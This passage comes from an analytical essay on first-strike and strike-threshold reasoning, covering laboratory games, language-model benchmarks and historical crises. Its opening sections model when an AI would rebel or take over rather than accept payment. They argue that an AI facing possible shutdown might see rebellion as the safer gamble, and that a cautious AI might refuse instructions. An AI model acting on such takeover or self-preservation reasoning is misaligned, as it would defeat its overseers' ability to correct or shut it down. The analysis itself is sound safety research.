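Both sides must also value future trades enough when they decide. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade counts for 99.9 percent as much as the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and no number of trades is enough. The discount per trade might be far smaller if the two sides traded thousands of times a day. But a recurring chance that trade will break down has the same effect as discounting, so both sides need to expect the arrangement to last.

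People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could keep hiring people even after it could do every job better, because doing simple work itself would take time from something more valuable. They acknowledge that if human labour lost all its value to AIs, the rights would stop protecting people once the AIs had bought the resources they wanted. There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups, and Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, however, neither side could do entirely without the other's work.

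### Paying a cautious AI

A simpler approach is to pay the AI not to rebel. Suppose a successful rebellion is worth 1 to it, and a failed rebellion and a broken promise of payment are both worth 0. Let *s* be the probability that a rebellion succeeds, *w* the value of the payment, and *t* the probability that people keep their promise. Cooperation is worth *tw* and rebellion is worth *s*, so the AI should cooperate only if

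*t* > *s*/*w*.

If a rebellion would succeed 80 percent of the time and the promised payment is worth 0.9 times as much as total victory, the AI cooperates only if it is more than 89 percent confident that people will keep the promise. A larger payment lowers this threshold, but never below 80 percent. If a takeover were certain to succeed, no payment worth less than total victory would be enough, even if the AI trusted people completely.

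To an AI that values each additional unit of resources equally, a payment worth 0.9 means 90 percent of everything it could seize. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) therefore proposes training AIs so that resources have diminishing marginal utility for them. The paper's preferred utility function for wealth of *x* dollars is

*u*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−*αx*),

where a larger *α* means more caution. With *α* at 0.01, the first $230 is worth 0.9, and all the wealth in the universe can add only another 0.1. Such an AI would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of ruling the universe. Spread over time, a payment of that size comes to about 10 cents a day. An AI with an *α* of one in a million would need about $3.94 million, which could still be a bargain if its work were valuable enough.

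Small payments have other advantages. People can afford to keep their promises and build a record of doing so, and the AI cannot buy much power with what it earns. A rival trying to recruit the AI would have to be more trustworthy, since a bigger bribe would hardly matter. But too much caution is also a problem, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than work for a 51 percent chance of $394.

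This proposal cannot restrain an AI that is almost certain it would win, because people could not make their promise more certain than its victory. The hope expressed in the paper is that weaker AIs will help make the stronger ones safe. The proposal also depends on whether caution learned in small gambles carries over to the chance of a takeover, which nobody can safely train an AI on. Early experiments with language models suggest that it carries over substantially, though imperfectly.

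The AI might also see human control as the risk to remove. People could retrain it, stop paying it or change the world in ways that upset its plans, and a successful takeover would end those dangers. A party that wants only safety may gamble heavily to escape a lasting danger, so even an AI that was cautious about resources could rebel.

*Risk-Averse AIs* replies that an AI with this utility function would care almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing one. If it can spend its pay on its goals now, it has secured most of what it values, whatever happens later, so it should choose payment over rebellion whenever payment is more likely. The paper also considers an AI that wants to take over because people make the distant future unpredictable, and finds that a slightly larger payment outweighs this motive.

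The reply is convincing for an AI that can achieve its goals quickly, but weaker for one that must survive a long time to achieve them. If people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down each year, it has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century under their control. A rebellion with a 50 percent chance of making it permanently safe would be the more cautious choice. A daily wage would not change that unless the AI could use the money to protect its goals from its own shutdown.

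Caution can also lead an AI to disobey. Suppose an instruction would raise the chance of a catastrophe, but the AI could use its pay to reduce the harm if one occurred. If it is 50 percent sure it could do this, it will accept a doubling of the risk, and if it is 90 percent sure, it will accept a tenfold increase. When the original risk is tiny, a useful instruction might increase it a thousandfold, and the AI would refuse unless it was more than 99.9 percent sure. An AI that cared only about human welfare might even try to end humanity to prevent a worse future, much as Pettigrew's cautious donor preferred the Quiet End Foundation. The paper therefore advises companies to train a risk-averse AI to follow instructions within fixed limits, rather than give it the sole aim of maximising welfare.

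## Compare the theory with laboratory games and AI models

If the theory describes real behaviour, people should hold back more often when the strike threshold is high, and strike when it is so low that even a slight suspicion exceeds it. Economists and psychologists have tested this by paying people to play such games. More recently, researchers have given the same games to AI systems.

### Does risk dominance predict choices?

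The first stag hunt experiment, in 1992, used a game in which hare was risk-dominant, and nearly everyone who played without communicating chose hare. Later experiments gave mixed results. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight of them, with 970 subjects. In the two set-ups where stag was risk-dominant, most people were choosing stag by the eighth round. In the others, the share choosing stag by then ranged from zero to 90 percent.

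In these games, hare is the better choice when the probability that the partner hunts hare is above a threshold, which corresponds to the strike threshold. In 72 percent of the earlier set-ups, this threshold was between 20 and 33 percent, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran their own experiment with a wider range. Seventy students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Players always earned 90 points for hunting stag together and 60 for hunting hare together, but the other two payoffs varied. The table shows eight of the 16 games.

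| Hare while the partner hunts stag | Stag while the partner hunts hare | Threshold | Hunted stag in round 1 | Hunted stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 9% | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 10 | 33% | 44% | 10% |
| 45 | 10 | 47% | 43% | 19% |
| 45 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 40% |
| 25 | 10 | 57% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 60% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 76% | 84% | 97% |

Students tended to cooperate more when the threshold was higher, and this relationship strengthened as they gained experience, but making stag risk-dominant did not guarantee cooperation. When the threshold was 53 percent, only 40 percent of students hunted stag in the last round, fewer than in the game with a threshold of 20 percent. Results also varied widely between groups playing the same game. At a threshold of 57 percent, the share hunting stag rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below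 20 percent in another.

Cooperation also depended on how many games students played at once. Another 134 students played only one stag hunt per round. In a game with a threshold of 38 percent, their cooperation rose to a high level, whereas it fell to 20 percent among students who played that game alongside 15 other games. To test their suspicion that playing many games was more confusing, Dal Bó and colleagues complicated the single game by offering five actions instead of two, but people behaved much as they had before.

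A dislike of gambles doesn't explain the results either. In another version, students' points determined their chance of winning $35 rather than how much money they received, which should make even a cautious person care only about expected points. By the last round, the two versions did not differ significantly in any of the 16 games. This supports the distinction between risk dominance and risk aversion.

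### What the threshold leaves out

Risk dominance depends only on the thresholds, but real players also respond to how much better the good equilibrium is. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) compares two games that both have a threshold of about 46 percent but differ in the gap between the two equilibrium payoffs. In the first round, 64 percent of players hunted stag in the game with the smaller gap and 81 percent in the game with the larger gap. By round 75, the figures were 50 and 88 percent.

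Silva therefore proposes a measure that weighs the attraction of the stag against the risk of hunting it. Rescale the payoffs so that hunting stag together is worth 1 and hunting it alone is worth 0. Let *α* be the value of hunting hare together, and *β* the value of hunting hare while the other hunts stag. The measure is

(1 + e^(1−*β*−*α*)) / (1 + e^(*α*−1)),

and a value above 1 favours stag. In data from ten experiments, it predicted choices better than risk dominance did. For the hunters in Van Damme's table, who get 4 from a joint stag hunt, it comes to about 1.1. For the two rivals, whose worst payoff is −100, it falls to 0.7, so it agrees with risk dominance that they will strike.

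A larger joint benefit may affect choices by changing what people expect of each other. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) had people play a series of one-shot games without telling them the results, and also asked what they expected others to do. Payoff dominance and risk dominance each separately affected choices. People's differing expectations explained their response to risk dominance and most of their response to payoff dominance. So an extra benefit from peace that leaves the strike threshold unchanged may still make peace more likely by lowering each side's estimate of the chance of attack.

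The size and sign of the payoffs can also matter. In *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, Rydval and Ortmann gave students in Prague four games with the same threshold of 43 percent. The payoffs, in Czech koruna, differed only in that the experimenters multiplied them all by three or subtracted the same amount from each.

| Both hunt stag | Hunt stag alone | Hunt hare | Chose stag |
|---|---|---|---|
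| 80 | 10 | 50 | 48.0% |
| 240 | 30 | 150 | 47.5% |
| 20 | −50 | −10 | 58.2% |
| 60 | −150 | −30 | 47.5% |

In the third game, anyone who hunts hare is certain to lose 10 koruna. Rydval and Ortmann suggest that players expect others to avoid a sure loss, which makes hunting stag look safer. But tripling the payoffs removed the effect, perhaps because a possible loss of 150 koruna, about $5 at the time, was more frightening. The effect was modest, since about 70 percent of students made the same choice in both games of any pair the researchers compared. If the effect applied to armed rivals, the certain losses from an arms race might help them trust each other, while the fear of a much larger loss would make trust harder.

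### Do people strike out of fear?

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, designed a game that resembles a first strike more closely than the stag hunt does. Two players earn money over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses all their earnings, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike back. Attacking brings no money, so two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never do it. Yet up to 80 percent of subjects struck. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game and found no sign that people attacked out of pure nastiness, but a strong fear that others would. They also found that mutual trust could keep the peace.

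*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested a game in which each player sees a red button and gets the highest payoff if neither presses it. Pressing it costs the attacker a little and the victim more, and disables the victim's button. A significant share of people attacked when they played only once. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) confirmed in a study of 176 people that fear led to attacks but spite did not. Players attacked members of their own group and of another group at the same rate, but the experimenters had created these groups for the study and they had no history of hostility.

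In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic considers such attacks a mistake because neither player has any reason to expect one. But if a player knows that enough people press the button, fearing an attack is reasonable and pressing first need not be a mistake. Suppose a player loses 1 by pressing the button and 10 by being attacked. Pressing first is then better if the opponent is more than 10 percent likely to attack.

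### When both sides can arm

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to the first-strike game. They recruited 228 students at Monash University in Australia and paired them for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy a "rocket" for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost all their lottery earnings so far and 90 percent of what they would earn later. If the two players had the same number, the strike ruined both. If the attacker had fewer, it ruined only the attacker.

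| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Players see only their own rockets | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| As above, but the players can also trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

When players could see each other's rockets, nobody struck an equally armed opponent. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round and stayed at peace. In the other 17 pairs, one player got ahead, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them immediately. This fits the theory, in which striking loses its appeal if it also ruins the attacker. Staying equally armed was expensive, though, since a player who kept up to the end spent AU$12 on unused weapons.

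Hiding the rockets made attacks much rarer. In 16 pairs, one player was ahead without knowing it, and none of those pairs fought. An attacker who cannot see the other side's weapons has to allow for the chance that a strike will ruin both, which raises the strike threshold. All three attacks in this version ruined both players, and one attacker said afterwards that it had been a mistake. Players still spent about as much on rockets as they did when both sides' rockets were visible.

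Most strikes came when one player had only a small lead. In the version where one player started half a rocket ahead, nine of the 30 favoured players struck in the first round. In four other pairs, the player who started behind overtook the favoured one and attacked. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the gap was only half a rocket, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half. A player with a narrow lead may lose it in the next round, and so has a reason to attack immediately. A wider lead removes that reason, much as Chassang and Padro i Miquel argued that unequal strength can help keep the peace. But the players chose how far apart to stay, so those who kept a wide gap may have been more peaceful to begin with.

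The version with trade let players bargain over AU$7 in each round, and most of them split it equally. If the lotteries pay about AU$2.50 a round, a player who is never attacked earns about AU$30 without trade. A player who struck at the start would keep AU$28.50, while one who was struck at the start would keep only AU$3. Ignoring the money spent on rockets, the strike threshold is about 6 percent. With trade, peace is worth AU$42 and the other two figures stay the same, so the threshold rises to about 35 percent. This increase could plausibly explain why attacks fell from 70 to 27 percent. But the players also spent up to a minute bargaining in each round, and this contact may have built some trust by itself.

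These attacks were mostly about present fears. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested what happens when one side expects to become weaker later. In each of two stages, the rising power made an offer and the declining power either accepted it or fought. The rising power's chance of winning increased between the stages. As the theory predicts, wars were less common when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising power could commit to a later offer. Communication and repeated play also made wars less common.

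### How close the laboratory comes to ruin

Deactivation in these games resembles a terminal outcome because the victim loses nearly everything and can no longer affect the result. But the loss ends with the experiment and involves only small amounts of money. Participants in the arms-race experiment earned an average of AU$31.50 for about an hour, including a show-up fee.

Experimenters cannot easily impose large losses either. In the Prague study, two of the students selected for payment owed 50 koruna. One never came to pay, and the experimenters told the other that paying was optional. Subjects who suspect that nobody will enforce a loss have less reason to fear it, so the study may understate how much a large loss discourages cooperation.

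Small stakes also make it hard to test the very low strike thresholds that a terminal loss creates. The lowest threshold in the Brown experiment was 9 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for a party that can strike safely and would otherwise lose 1,000. An experimenter could reproduce the 0.2 percent threshold with a possible loss of $30 by making restraint worth only 6 cents more than striking. But many subjects would hardly notice 6 cents, whereas a government that chose a first strike over peace would give up a great deal, so the experiment would not test the same decision.

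Larger stakes might make people either more or less willing to strike. A real leader has more to fear from an attack, but also more reason to check the evidence and, in many crises, more time to do so. Leaders also decide as part of a group. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier studies which found that people become greedier when they belong to a group and more fearful when they face one. The experiments show that fear can cause attacks even when nobody gains from them, but the share of pairs that fought in the laboratory, 45 or 70 percent, can't be used to estimate how often states would fight.

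### Language models in high-stakes games

AI systems can play the same games, but those that choose by reading a description should be treated separately from those that learn by trial and error. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 invented scenarios about AI risks. In one scenario, a model advises a defence minister on whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. The scenarios include 317 stag hunts, 379 games of Chicken and 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the main test, each model made the choices for both sides separately. The table shows how often some of the models reached the best joint outcome.

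| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Models that cooperated in one game often did not cooperate in another. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always betrayed the other side in the Prisoner's Dilemma but usually cooperated in the stag hunt, while GPT-5.2 did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative. Most models avoided disaster in Chicken, and Cobben and colleagues think the catastrophic payoff deterred them from risking it.

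The stag hunt results do not show whether the models follow risk dominance, because the researchers checked only that each scenario ranked the outcomes correctly. A scenario with a strike threshold of 10 percent and one with a threshold of 90 percent would both count as stag hunts. A test that systematically varied the payoffs, like the one at Brown, would be more informative. The results also overstate how well the models coordinate, because the same model played both sides. When different models played each other, the overall success rate was about six percentage points lower.

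Small changes to the prompt affected the models' choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, adding numerical payoffs to the stories made the models choose the best joint outcome less often, by 10.6 percentage points on average. The effect was largest in the GPT-5 models and a few others, and some models hardly changed. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models chose mutual betrayal, the equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 91 percent of the time. In simple coordination games, changing the order of the options lowered success by about ten points. So a model that is cautious in a story about autonomous weapons may act differently when an official gives it the same problem as a table of numbers.

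Six of the models also played versions in which the prompt described a way to cooperate. A trusted mediator who made private recommendations to both sides raised the rate of best joint outcomes by an average of 31 percentage points across all the games. Binding contracts raised it by only three points. In Chicken, contracts increased the crash rate from 6 to 38 percent, as models often drove straight after reading that the other side would swerve. Exchanging messages increased the crash rate to 26 percent. A promise of restraint in Chicken can therefore encourage aggression if the other side believes it.

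None of these models had anything of its own at stake. Cobben and colleagues found signs that a model knew it was being tested and changed its behaviour as a result in only 0.34 percent of the reasoning they checked. Their check would miss a model that noticed the test but didn't mention it in its reasoning. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so its percentages may not apply to later ones.

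### Agents that learn from payoffs

Reinforcement learning systems try actions, receive payoffs and gradually favour whatever has worked. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) reports simulations, with no human participants, in which simple learners of this kind played each other for 50,000 rounds. The learners labelled "AI" maximised their average payoff, while those labelled "human" followed formulas based on prospect theory.

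In the stag hunt, most pairs of people learned to hunt stag together, but two AI learners with no memory of earlier rounds settled on hare. When they could remember the previous two rounds, each hunted stag about half the time. Risk dominance cannot explain the difference between people and AI here, because neither action is risk-dominant in this game. Hunting stag together paid 3, hunting it alone paid 0, and hunting hare paid 2 or 1 depending on the other player, so stag and hare have the same expected payoff when the other player is 50 percent likely to hunt stag.

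Some of the cooperation came directly from the researchers' assumptions. One type of simulated human knows all the payoffs and assumes that the other player will make the best reply to whatever it does. In the stag hunt, it expects stag to be met with stag and hare with hare, so it always hunts stag. But in Chicken, two such players both drive straight, each expecting the other to swerve in response, and they crash every time. A party that relies on its rival to respond sensibly therefore needs to know which game they are playing and whether the rival expects the same of it.

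These systems also cannot prepare for a terminal outcome by learning from payoffs. In Waldner and colleagues' version of Chicken, each player loses 10 points in a crash and the next round starts as usual, so a learner can crash many times before it changes its behaviour. It could not learn this way if the first crash ended the game permanently.

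## Compare the theory with past crises and wars

If a slight suspicion were usually enough to make governments strike first, many wars would have begun because one side expected an attack within days or weeks. Dan Reiter looked for such wars in a 1995 article subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen". He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it expected the other side to attack soon. He found that three of the 67 interstate wars between 1816 and 1980 met this definition: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

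Preventive wars are more common. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) lists eight between major powers since 1792, including Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941. Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) estimates that 29 percent of 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive, or 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding rules. Lindley mostly inferred motives from existing databases. If a state that accepted the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it, he assumed the attacker acted out of fear. This method cannot separate preemptive from preventive wars, and it can miss attackers that were both frightened and ambitious.

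The databases are also unreliable. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* found that more than 30 percent of the 95 wars in the standard list needed a correction to at least one basic fact, such as who started the war or who won. Reclassifying a single war would change Reiter's count by a third.

A more serious problem is that these studies count only wars. A leader who fears an attack but doesn't strike first may leave no war to count and no record of the fear. If Reiter's three wars came out of ten crises in which someone expected an imminent attack, such fear is very dangerous, but if they came out of a thousand, leaders nearly always resist it. Nobody knows the number of crises, so the best evidence comes from cases where historians can see what leaders feared, how likely they thought it was, and whether striking made them safer.

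### July 1914

After a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne in 1914, Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia with Germany's encouragement, and Russia backed Serbia. German generals had long feared a war on two fronts because, according to RAND, they thought they could defeat either France or Russia alone but would struggle against both. They planned to beat France quickly, before Russia was ready to fight. Russia was rearming and improving its railways, so the plan would soon stop working. The chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had told the foreign secretary that spring that Russia would complete its rearmament in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win.

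Moltke was describing a preventive war, but the crisis also gave Germany a preemptive motive. Once Russia began to mobilise at the end of July, each day Germany waited left it less time to defeat France. RAND lists Germany's war against Russia as preventive and also calls the July crisis a classic example of preemption. Reiter's count therefore depends on which motive the coder considers decisive.

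Historians disagree about whether fear was the main motive. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted to dominate Europe and used the crisis to try. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among all the powers, whose leaders misread each other and accepted great risks. If Fischer is right, *G* was negative for Germany and no reassurance would have stopped Germany. The crisis was closer to a stag hunt if Clark is right, and better information might have helped.

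They also disagree about what the generals expected from war. In *Striking First*, Betts (2003) blames the catastrophe of 1914 on "mistaken hopes for a short, successful war". On that view, the planners greatly underestimated the chance that striking would ruin them. Keir Lieber argued in 2007 that the German generals expected a long and terrible war and chose it anyway. If Lieber is right, they resembled the party in the earlier example that accepts a large immediate risk to escape a lasting one.

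Either way, the attack did not make Germany's rulers safer. The army's plan required an invasion of Belgium, which brought in Britain, the country German diplomats were trying hard to keep out. RAND notes that the policymakers did not know the plan depended on invading Belgium. By the end of 1918 the German, Austrian and Russian monarchies had all fallen. Defeat was terminal for the German monarchy but not for the German people, so a calculation made on the people's behalf should have counted defeat as a smaller loss.

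Political scientists have drawn general lessons from 1914, especially Jervis's idea that wars are more likely when attack has the advantage. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) found only mixed support for that idea over a much longer period.

### America's atomic monopoly

After 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials knew this would not last. Some feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy the country. Students and faculty at the Air War College concluded in June 1948 that the only way to be secure appeared to be to attack before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs. Others argued publicly for attacking first. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in August 1950 that Americans should become the "first aggressor for peace", and General Orvil Anderson told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases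 in a week.

RAND describes these advocates as a small minority. Truman had approved a policy paper rejecting preventive war in April 1950. He reprimanded Matthews and had the air force remove Anderson from his command. W. Stuart Symington, who headed the board that planned for wartime resources, proposed a strategy that could lead to an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. Truman called the memo "Top Secret malarky".

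Senior US officials also considered the idea. When China entered the Korean War in November 1950, the director of the CIA asked how far things had to go before the United States attacked "the problem at its heart, namely Moscow". Truman's diary shows that he considered ending the war with a nuclear ultimatum to Stalin. In 1953 Vice President Nixon wanted decisions on Korea to take into account that the Soviet Union would one day be able to deal a critical blow, and Eisenhower commissioned a study of that longer-term danger.

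Historians disagree about how strong the impulse toward preventive war was. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study held by the US Defense Department, says that calls for preventive war "never got a serious hearing". A roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians of foreign policy, reports Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the impulse was much stronger than many scholars think. Most of the evidence fits both views, because presidents could take the danger seriously and still find a strike unattractive.

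The advocates argued mainly from what the Soviet Union would be able to do, and said less about how likely it was to do it. In *Foreign Service Dispatch 116, of September 8, 1952* (1952), an American diplomat addressed the likelihood. He judged that in 1945 the Soviet leaders had wanted to avoid another major war for as long as fifteen or twenty years, because they had to rebuild their country.

A strike also seemed unlikely to work. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The United States would therefore have started the war it feared without eliminating the Soviet Union as an enemy.

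### Israel in June 1967

Egypt moved troops into the Sinai desert in May 1967, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. In late May, Israel's cabinet split evenly over going to war and waited. On 5 June Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and it won the war in six days.

Betts considers Israel's case the only clearly justified preemption among Reiter's three. He argues that the evidence of a coming attack was as good as such evidence ever gets, and that Israel was too narrow to absorb an invasion safely. Israel also could not wait long, because its army depended on reservists whose absence from their jobs was stopping the economy.

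Other evidence suggests the danger was smaller. Yitzhak Rabin, who commanded Israel's forces in 1967, said in 1968 that he did not believe Egypt's president, Nasser, wanted war, and that the troops Nasser first sent to Sinai were too few for an offensive. Menachem Begin, who joined the cabinet just before the attack, said in 1982 that the Egyptian build-up did not prove an attack was coming. However, the historian Michael Oren describes an Egyptian plan to attack on 27 May, which Nasser cancelled. Israel therefore had reason to be afraid, though the cancellation suggests that Egypt could still be deterred.

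The CIA also thought Israel could defend itself against simultaneous attacks on all its borders. If so, waiting was less dangerous than many Israelis believed. Suppose ruin is so large a loss that other costs barely affect the choice, and that Israel's chance of ruin is 1 percent if it strikes a restrained Egypt and 5 percent if both strike. If Israel's chance of ruin after holding back and being attacked is 50 percent, striking first is the better choice once the chance of an Egyptian attack exceeds about 2 percent. If Israel's chance of ruin in that case is only 10 percent, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. So historians who agree about Egypt's intentions can still disagree about whether the attack was necessary.

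The 1967 strike did remove the immediate threat, unlike Israel's preventive attack on Egypt in 1956. Betts says the 1956 attack accomplished little and embittered Egypt, which helped bring about the crisis of 1967. But the success of 1967 also misled Israel's armed forces, which, according to RAND, assumed that the next war would begin with another first strike. In October 1973 the government decided that striking first would do too much political harm, and the army had to improvise a defence. Israel lost far more soldiers than in 1967 but survived. This is some evidence that waiting need not have been fatal in 1967 either, although in 1973 Israel held the Sinai, which gave it more room to retreat.

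### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

In 1983, Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack. Their intelligence services had been looking for signs of one since 1981, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, which worsened relations with the United States.

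Just after midnight on 26 September, a satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the warning centre, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later said he had thought the odds that it was real were about even. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning.

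Petrov was right to consider the number of missiles. In the earlier table of alarms, a prior probability of 1 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent make an attack 49 percent likely after an alarm, close to his own estimate. If only one real attack in fifty would appear as so few missiles, but every false alarm would, the probability falls to about 2 percent.

The claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war may be exaggerated. He had no authority to launch missiles, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a launch would have required confirmation from several systems. His superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, but they would have had only minutes, and nobody can know what frightened leaders would have done if he had reported a real attack.

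A Soviet launch would not have made the Soviet Union safer even if the alarm had been real, because American submarines could have retaliated. Because the alarm was false, a launch would almost certainly have brought ruin on a country that was not under attack. When striking first offers so little protection, the strike threshold is close to 100 percent, so a 50 percent chance that the attack was real was a reason to wait.

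### Iraq and the one percent doctrine

In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes a meeting in November 2001, after American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1 percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind argues that this reasoning shaped the policy that led to the invasion of Iraq in 2003, although Cheney's remark was not about Iraq.

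Expected utility theory can justify a drastic response to a 1 percent danger if the loss is large enough. But treating the danger as certain makes a precaution seem a hundred times as valuable as it is. It also fails to treat the response's own risks the same way. An official who treated a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from invading Iraq as certain would have had to reject the invasion.

The main fear about Iraq was that Saddam Hussein would get nuclear weapons, or would give chemical or biological weapons to terrorists. American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that he already had chemical and biological weapons. But in October 2002 the CIA told Congress that he was unlikely to start an attack with them in the foreseeable future, and much more likely to use them if the United States attacked first. On that assessment, an invasion meant to prevent such an attack would make one more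 likely.

Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Betts argued that deterrence had worked against Saddam whenever the United States had made a clear threat. Saddam had not used chemical or biological weapons even as he was losing the 1991 war. Betts concluded that the burden of proof falls on those who want to strike first, because they would accept the certain harm of a war to prevent an attack that might not happen.

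An earlier preventive attack on Iraq had given reason for doubt. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. Betts points out that Iraq lacked the other facilities needed to make a bomb, and that within a decade it had developed a way to enrich uranium. He finds it hard to tell whether the raid delayed Iraq's programme or spurred it.

After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The war killed well over 100,000 Iraqis and nearly 4,500 American soldiers, and the group that became Islamic State grew out of the insurgency. The invasion did rule out a future Iraqi bomb under Saddam, so its defenders can say it removed a small long-term risk.

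Scholars still disagree about the motive. Melvyn Leffler's *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) emphasises fear after the September 2001 attacks, while Ahsan Butt argues that the United States mainly wanted to display its power. *Unfair fights*, a statistical study of rivals seeking nuclear weapons, finds that the risk of preventive conflict is greatest when a dominant power faces a weak but rising state, which suggests one reason Iraq was a likely target. In the terms used here, a dominant attacker has a lower threshold for striking because it expects little chance of ruin from doing so.

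### Why leaders usually held back

Levy, a political scientist, notes that historians find preventive logic in many decisions for war, meaning that leaders chose to fight now rather than risk fighting later from a weaker position. He connects this logic to the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power. Much of this reasoning involves fear of a permanent loss, yet many leaders who had such fears did not strike.

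Fear of retaliation is probably the best explanation for restraint once both superpowers had large nuclear arsenals. It explains restraint less well in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union could not have bombed American cities with atomic weapons, although its army could have taken much of Europe in response.

Leaders also doubted their information. Betts thinks preemption is rare because a government can seldom tell whether a rival's preparations are aggressive or merely cautious. He believes China attacked in Korea to stop an invasion that almost certainly would not have come. Doubts about whether a strike would work can matter as much. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's advisers spent some time debating whether to bomb the Soviet missile sites before they asked the military how well the bombing would work, and RAND calls the answer "sobering".

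The experience of attackers supports this caution. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started large wars won 43 percent of them after 1900 and only 33 percent after 1945. Lindley puts the figure at 73 percent for the nineteenth century. These figures cover wars of conquest as well as wars of fear, and failing to win is much less serious than being ruined, but they suggest that planners confident enough to attack were often wrong.

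Fear of political damage clearly influenced Israel in 1973. It also affected the United States, which needed its allies. In July 1950, American officials asked British officials about attacking the Soviet Union if China entered the Korean War, and dropped the idea when they got no support. In December 1953, Dulles (1953), the American secretary of state, recorded a warning from Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, that a quick use of atomic weapons would repel most of the world.

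*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives moral aversion to starting a war as the most important reason why the United States did not exploit its atomic monopoly. Former Secretary of War Henry Stimson publicly called preventive war "worse than nonsense" and said that Americans could not launch one without deserting their inheritance. Such statements are hard to weigh as evidence of motive, because a leader who already thinks a war would fail loses nothing by also calling it wrong. The government had used atomic bombs in 1945, so its objection was to starting a war rather than to the weapon.

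Moral and political objections to striking first create a difficulty for the theory. They raise the strike threshold by making it worse to attack a peaceful rival, but any objection of fixed weight becomes negligible if the possible loss is large enough. If these objections were decisive, the leaders must have thought the expected loss from waiting was fairly small, or treated starting a war as forbidden whatever the calculation. Truman's dismissal of Symington's memo fits the first explanation, and Stimson's words fit the second. A party that relies on its rival's moral restraint needs to know which applies, because objections that the rival merely weighs against other considerations may stop mattering when it becomes more afraid.

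### What survival shows

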